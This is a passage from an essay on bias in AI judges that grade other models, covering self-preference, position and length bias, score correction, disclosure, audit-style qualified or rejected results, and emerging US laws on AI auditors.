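*Who Judges Matters* (2026) supports this rule. It compares how much support a model family's answers get from a judge in the same family and from other judges. Every family tested got significantly more support from its own judge, and answer quality can't explain the difference because the answers were the same in both cases. But swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, so more reliable judges might show a different effect.

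Evaluators can apply a ban without human grades, and anyone who knows the models' origins can check that they followed it. Under a ban, evaluators also can't argue that their own model is the exception. American auditing standards are just as strict, requiring accountants who aren't independent to disclaim an opinion.

However, family is only one source of differential bias. In the biology test described earlier, Fiedler found that an unrelated judge put the wrong model ahead by 12.7 points. A strict ban on related judges could lead an evaluator to replace one that people have validated with an unrelated one that nobody has checked. A model's bias can be measured by having it grade the same 500 answers as a panel of people, whereas accountants can't re-audit a company 500 times. It therefore seems reasonable to avoid related judges by default, but to allow one if independent people have measured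 its bias on the systems being compared.

*Beyond Leaderboards* supports the rule but doesn't follow it in its chatbot test, where the judge belongs to the same family as one of the models compared. The paper lists this as a limitation.

### Correct the score and publish it

Lee and colleagues want evaluators to publish a corrected score with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the correction. The best argument for this is that an evaluator who knows a score is too high, and roughly by how much, has little reason to keep it as the main result.

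They also show that a correction soon reduces the bias. If a judge is right with probability q on both good and bad answers, the corrected score is less biased than the raw one once the validation sample has roughly this many answers, half of them good:

2q ÷ (2q − 1)²

The formula gives about 3 human-graded answers for a judge that is right 90% of the time, 30 for one that is right 60% of the time, and 110 for one that is right 55% of the time. But it accounts only for bias. With 30 human grades and a judge that is right 60% of the time, random error would make the interval cover almost every score from 0% to 100%.

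Fiedler agrees that raw grades need correction, but found cases where correction made the estimate worse. In one simulation, the true gap between two systems was 5 points. The judge's true-pass rate exceeded its false-pass rate by 30 points for one system and by 60 for the other. Correcting both systems' grades with the same error rates gave a more biased estimate of the gap than the raw grades did, and its interval contained the true gap less often. In such cases, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the method that gives the most favourable number.

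An evaluator who corrects a score should still publish the raw one, because a reader who doubts the correction can't undo it otherwise.

### Disclose everything and let readers decide

Chehbouni and colleagues' cards set no thresholds, on the grounds that how good a judge must be depends on the task. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) similarly proposes that organisations using AI in public services choose their own measures and thresholds, but provide evidence in a short assurance record. The record would include the intended use, why errors matter in that use, the version tested, any cases left out, and whether the main conclusions change under other reasonable settings.

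The case for disclosure is that evaluators don't know every decision their readers face. Someone choosing a free chatbot for recipes can ignore a 6-point bias towards Alder, while a hospital probably can't. If the evaluator withholds the result, neither can judge whether the bias matters for their decision.

Using a better judge doesn't remove the need to disclose its bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges and found that the more accurate ones were less affected by the order of the answers. But MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed.

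The main problem is that people in the disclosure experiments adjusted too little for a bias or not at all. Full disclosure is enough for a reader with the time and skill to redo the calculation. Most people who look at a leaderboard won't do that, so the evaluator also has to get the headline result right.

### Reject only if the conclusion depends on the bias

*User as Code* (2026) compares memory systems for AI assistants. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and graded the answers for every system. To check for self-preference, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 regrade every answer. Claude was slightly stricter with all the systems, but the ranking stayed the same and the lead of the researchers' own system grew, so they kept Gemini's grades as the headline result.

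That was reasonable, but it was also an easy case. Gemini wrote the answers for all the systems, so any preference for its own writing would have raised their scores by similar amounts. The check is more demanding when the systems run on different models, as in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). There, two judges scored agents that try to explain the inner workings of neural networks. These are the results on one measure of accuracy:

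| Model behind the agent | Score from the GPT-5.4 judge | Score from the Gemini 3.1 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Claude | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Both judges produce the same ranking, so the claim that Gemini did better than GPT-5.4 doesn't depend on which judge the evaluator uses. But the size of Gemini's lead does depend on the judge, at 0.12 with GPT-5.4 and 0.23 with Gemini. The researchers report the lower of the two judges' scores for each example, so that neither judge can raise a score by itself. This is sensible, though it also penalises a system whose answers the judges disagree about more often.

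Rejecting only the claims that depend on a judge's bias seems the best general rule, because it separates harmful biases from harmless ones. But two judges can share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that a claim is unaffected by it. Evaluators can also keep weakening a claim after seeing the results until it no longer depends on the bias. They can prevent this by writing down the claim before grading starts.

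### The audit table applied to judges

Under ISA 705, an auditor's opinion depends on whether the accounts contain an error or the auditor lacks evidence, and on whether the effect is pervasive. A bias that someone has measured but not corrected resembles an error in the accounts. A judge that nobody has validated resembles missing evidence. Here are four versions of an invented leaderboard with ten chatbots, including Alder and Birch, each tested in several languages:

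| | Affects part of the leaderboard | Affects nearly every score |
|---|---|---|
| Measured but uncorrected bias | Qualify: the judge favours Alder by 6 points and treats the other nine alike | Reject as misleading: the judge rewards length, and the chatbots' answers differ greatly in length |
| Judge not validated | Qualify: people checked the judge's grades in every language except Welsh | Reject as unsupported: nobody compared any of the judge's grades with people's |

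If the judge favours only Alder, only the nine of the leaderboard's 45 pairs that include Alder are in doubt. The evaluator can publish the ranking as valid "except for the effects of" the bias on Alder's position, and state the size of the bias.

Suppose the validation sample shows that the judge adds 2 points out of 100 for every extra hundred words. The chatbots' average answer lengths range from 150 to 600 words, so the bias can move two chatbots up to 9 points apart. If most of the true gaps are smaller than that and the evaluator can't correct the scores, the ranking is mainly a ranking by length. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) reached a similar verdict on AI judges of marketing ideas, concluding that nobody should use them to select or rank models. The judges' rankings usually had a correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels, and changing the judge often changed the order.

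The Welsh scores may be accurate, so the evaluator writes "except for the possible effects of" the missing check. A reader who needs a chatbot only in English can ignore this qualification.

If nobody has validated the judge, as in eight of the 33 multilingual studies mentioned earlier, the evaluator has no basis for an opinion. It matters whether the evaluator rejects a result as "misleading" or as "unsupported". Readers should disregard a misleading ranking, but an unsupported one might be right, and someone could find out by collecting human grades.

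DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, a template for assessing whole AI systems, treats missing evidence more harshly. Its lowest rating, 1, is for "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", while a system that fails basic industry expectations gets a 2. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) explains how to combine these ratings. If lack of access prevents assessors from rating even one subcategory, the whole system gets a 1. Under that rule, the missing Welsh check would give the entire leaderboard a 1. This seems too severe for an evaluator with one honest gap, but it means that a company gains nothing by hiding a damaging document.

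### Four questions to ask in order

An evaluator who has found, or suspects, a bias can work through these questions:

1. Has anyone measured the bias for these systems on this task?
2. Can the evaluator correct it?
3. Does the conclusion survive every plausible amount of bias?
4. What decision will someone base on the result?

If nobody has measured the bias, the evaluator should collect a validation sample. If that is impossible, they can work out how large the bias would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Suppose Alder won 90% of its comparisons with Birch. Bias would have to account for more than 40 points of that win rate to reverse the result. Yang and colleagues measured a smaller bias, 31 points, in LongCat-Flash-Chat's preference for itself, so flagging the result might be enough. But Soumik found preferences of up to 76 points for formatted text, so the evaluator would first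 have to check that both chatbots format their answers alike. If a bias large enough to reverse the result is still plausible after such checks, the evaluator should reject the result as unsupported.

A correction needs a judge that can tell good answers from bad ones, and usually a separate random sample of human grades for each system. Fiedler sets no threshold that the judge must pass, and treats checks on these requirements as warning signals. If the checks raise no concerns, the evaluator reports the corrected score as the main result. Otherwise, the evaluator keeps the raw score and qualifies it.

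For the third question, the evaluator compares the tipping point with the range of plausible bias. The judge favours Alder by between 2 and 10 points. If Alder had won 65% of the 1,000 comparisons, the tipping point would be 15 points, and the claim that Alder is better would still hold, even after allowing about 3 points for random error. With a 58% win rate, the tipping point is 8 points, which is inside the range, so the evaluator has to drop the claim. The evaluator can still publish the scores with a qualification, because they may support other conclusions.

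The decision the result will inform comes last because it affects how much certainty people need, not what the grades show. A qualified result is enough for choosing which chatbot to try first, but a government about to buy one for a million people can afford to collect a few hundred more human grades.

### Why the direction of the bias matters

A judge that overstates how dangerous a model is tends to make people more careful, while one that overstates how safe it is tends to make them less careful. Suppose a company runs two tests before releasing a model. It gives the model hacking tasks and adds safeguards if the model succeeds at more than 20% of them. It also sends the model 1,000 harmful requests and delays the release if more than 4% of the replies are harmful.

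| Test | Judge's mistake | Reported | True | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | Accepts some attempts that failed | 22% | 17% | The company adds safeguards it didn't need |
| Harmful requests | Misses 20 of the 50 harmful replies | 3% | 5% | The company releases a model that should have failed |

The mistake on the hacking tasks wastes the company's time and money, while the mistake on the harmful requests puts other people at risk. If the evaluator knows only the direction of each bias, the company can therefore use the hacking score for this decision with a qualification, but it should reject the 3% on harmful requests as evidence of safety until someone has corrected it. A hacking score of 15% would have been even more useful, because the model would have been below the limit although the judge exaggerates the danger.

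Whether an error is cautious depends on who uses the score. The 22% would mislead a security firm that buys the model to test its own defences, because the firm would expect more successful attacks than it gets. A developer looking for investors may also want to exaggerate what its model can do. An evaluator who describes an error as cautious therefore has to say which decision it is cautious for.

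### Three ways to report systems A and B

In the earlier example, the judge passed 74% of A's 2,000 answers and 70% of B's. Suppose that people then graded 200 random answers from each system, and found the error rates used before. A qualified result could read:

> The judge passed 74% of System A's answers and 70% of System B's, but this qualified result does not show that A is better than B. Apart from the effects of the judge's errors, the figures are good estimates of accuracy. The judge's developer made neither system. People graded 200 random answers from each system. In these samples, the judge had passed about 90% of both systems' correct answers, 30% of A's wrong answers and 20% of B's. Correcting for these errors reduces A's lead from 4.0 points to 1.9 (95% interval −9.4 to 13.2). B would be ahead if the judge passed more than 34% of A's wrong answers, and the sample is consistent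 with any rate from 18% to 42%.

A flagged result is much shorter:

> **Flagged result**
>
> System A: 74%†  System B: 70%†
>
> † The judge's error rates may differ between these systems.

And here is the rejected version:

> **Rejected result**
>
> We cannot tell from the judge's grades whether System A or System B is more accurate. We have withdrawn the comparison until people have graded more answers. The individual grades remain available for other uses.

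The claim that A is better fails the third question, so none of the statements includes it. The qualified statement is the most useful because readers can use its figures to answer other questions. For example, a buyer who needs at least 60% accuracy can work out from the error rates that A's true score is probably between 65% and 82% and B's between 64% and 79%, so both systems qualify.

Sorting a table of flagged scores still puts A above B, so the evaluator should also show them as tied. A plus or minus sign, like those on laboratory results, would tell readers more, but the evidence here is too weak for one because the difference between 30% and 20% could be due to chance in samples this small.

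Rejection makes sense if the evaluator ran the test only to choose between A and B, but it would be wasteful if people also wanted to know roughly how accurate each system is.

### Where the comparison with auditing breaks down

Auditors have a long-standing, if imperfect, idea of how large an error has to be before it matters, but AI evaluators have no equivalent. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) shows how much the choice of limit affects whether a judge is called biased. It put judges through twelve tests for bias and counted a bias only if it changed more than a set share of verdicts beyond chance. The median language-model judge of 2026 was biased in six of the tests when the limit was 2 verdicts in 100, and in three when it was 10 in 100. Statistical significance can't replace such a limit, because almost every test would then have counted as showing a bias.

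The accountants' 5% rule of thumb wouldn't work either. In the example above, the judge overstates A's score by 0.7 points and understates B's by 1.4. Both errors are well under 5%, but together they account for half of A's lead. The tipping point is a better standard because it depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make.

Evaluators also often judge their own work, while a company's auditor has to be an outsider. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews the literature on audits of how AI systems are put together. Most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, over half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor was, and the criteria varied widely. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so these findings describe a young field rather than a long record of bad audits. Still, the review concludes that these audits are closer to ordinary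 evaluations than to formal audits.

An evaluator who made one of the systems has the same reasons to prefer a mild qualification as a company's managers do. The evaluator may also have chosen the judge, the questions and the people who check the grades. Wording borrowed from audit reports could then make the result look more independent than it is. The evaluator should state any such ties above the result.

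### Who should decide

Few laws deal with the quality of AI evaluations, but some now deal with auditors. In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says a developer counts as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York did not require independent audits.

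The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, uses terms familiar from accounting. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The developer has to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the amendment's definitions don't include "substantially" or "material", so auditors would have to work out what they mean.

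These audits examine what a company does rather than whether each of its scores is right. If a developer promised in its published safety framework to validate its AI judges but didn't, the auditor could report a deviation. If the framework didn't cover judges, the auditor might approve a company whose own model produced all its safety scores.

The amendment also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that had measured a large bias and published only the raw score would probably find it hard to use that defence, although one that had never checked for bias could try.

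While Illinois requires audits, California has started by regulating the auditors. CIO Dive reported in September 2026 that the governor had signed two bills. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of that bill, the minimum standards would apply to AI audits carried out under any state law.

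Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a much broader system. Independent auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security, choose their own measures, and state any reservations in their reports. Lead auditors would own no shares in the companies they audit. A body modelled on the PCAOB would set standards and could revoke an auditor's credentials. The proposal would deal with self-review better than either state's law. However, several of its contributors work for organisations that test AI and could gain work from the proposal. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors still have no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for advanced AI.

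Most leaderboards don't need an auditor. Before grading starts, their evaluators could publish the claim they want to test, the amount of bias they would tolerate, and what they will do if they find more. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend registering evaluation plans in advance, to stop people from fitting the criteria to the results. But when a developer makes claims about the safety of its own model, an outsider should decide whether to qualify or reject the result. In either case, readers have to decide how much risk they accept.

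Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change. By the same logic, evaluators should measure the bias again before applying an old qualification to grades from a new version of the judge.

### Would strict rules discourage disclosure?

A badly designed rule would punish honesty, because an evaluator who measures a bias may have to withdraw a result they could have kept by not checking. *Beyond Leaderboards* volunteered that its chatbot test used a related judge, and it would be perverse to reject that test while accepting others that don't name their judge.

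An unvalidated judge should be treated at least as harshly as one known to be biased. In the audit table, a leaderboard with no validation is already rejected as unsupported, so its evaluator can only gain by measuring the bias. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that when a company refuses an auditor access without good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is hiding. They cite ISA 705 as a precedent, although that standard normally leads the auditor to disclaim an opinion or resign.

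Evaluators could still try to get round the rule by checking too few answers to detect a bias. Basing the rule on the top of the plausible range prevents this, because a smaller sample widens the range and makes the result harder to publish. With 500 human-graded comparisons, the bias towards Alder is 6 points, give or take 4, so the evaluator has to allow for a bias of up to 10. With only 20 comparisons, the margin would be about 20 points, and the evaluator would have to allow for up to 26.

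Fear of lawsuits can also keep people quiet. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice. They want it to be narrow, so that either the developer or the auditor is still liable for harm. It wouldn't, and shouldn't, cover a developer who knowingly published a misleading score.

Brundage and colleagues warn that overly rigid rules may lead auditors to tick boxes while missing real risks, and that overly loose rules let companies shop for a favourable opinion. A fixed procedure with a threshold that varies by claim may avoid some of both problems, but nobody has tried it on a large scale.

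### Would anyone notice the flags?

Readers will probably ignore a flag that appears on almost every result. A leaderboard of 50 systems has 1,225 possible pairs. If the judge's developer made five of the systems, 225 pairs (18%) compare a related system with an unrelated one, and a flag for "judge related to a system under test" would mark all of them. Suppose the gap is small enough for a plausible bias to reverse it in only 40 of those pairs. Flagging just those would mark about 3% of all pairs, and each flag would mean that the order of the two systems is in doubt.

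A flag is also harder to ignore if it changes how a result is used or displayed. The EPA's staff can't use a measurement marked R to show that a site has released a pollutant, whether or not they have read the reviewer's explanation. A leaderboard could likewise give two systems the same rank whenever the judge's bias might reverse their order, so that even readers who skip the notes would see a tie.
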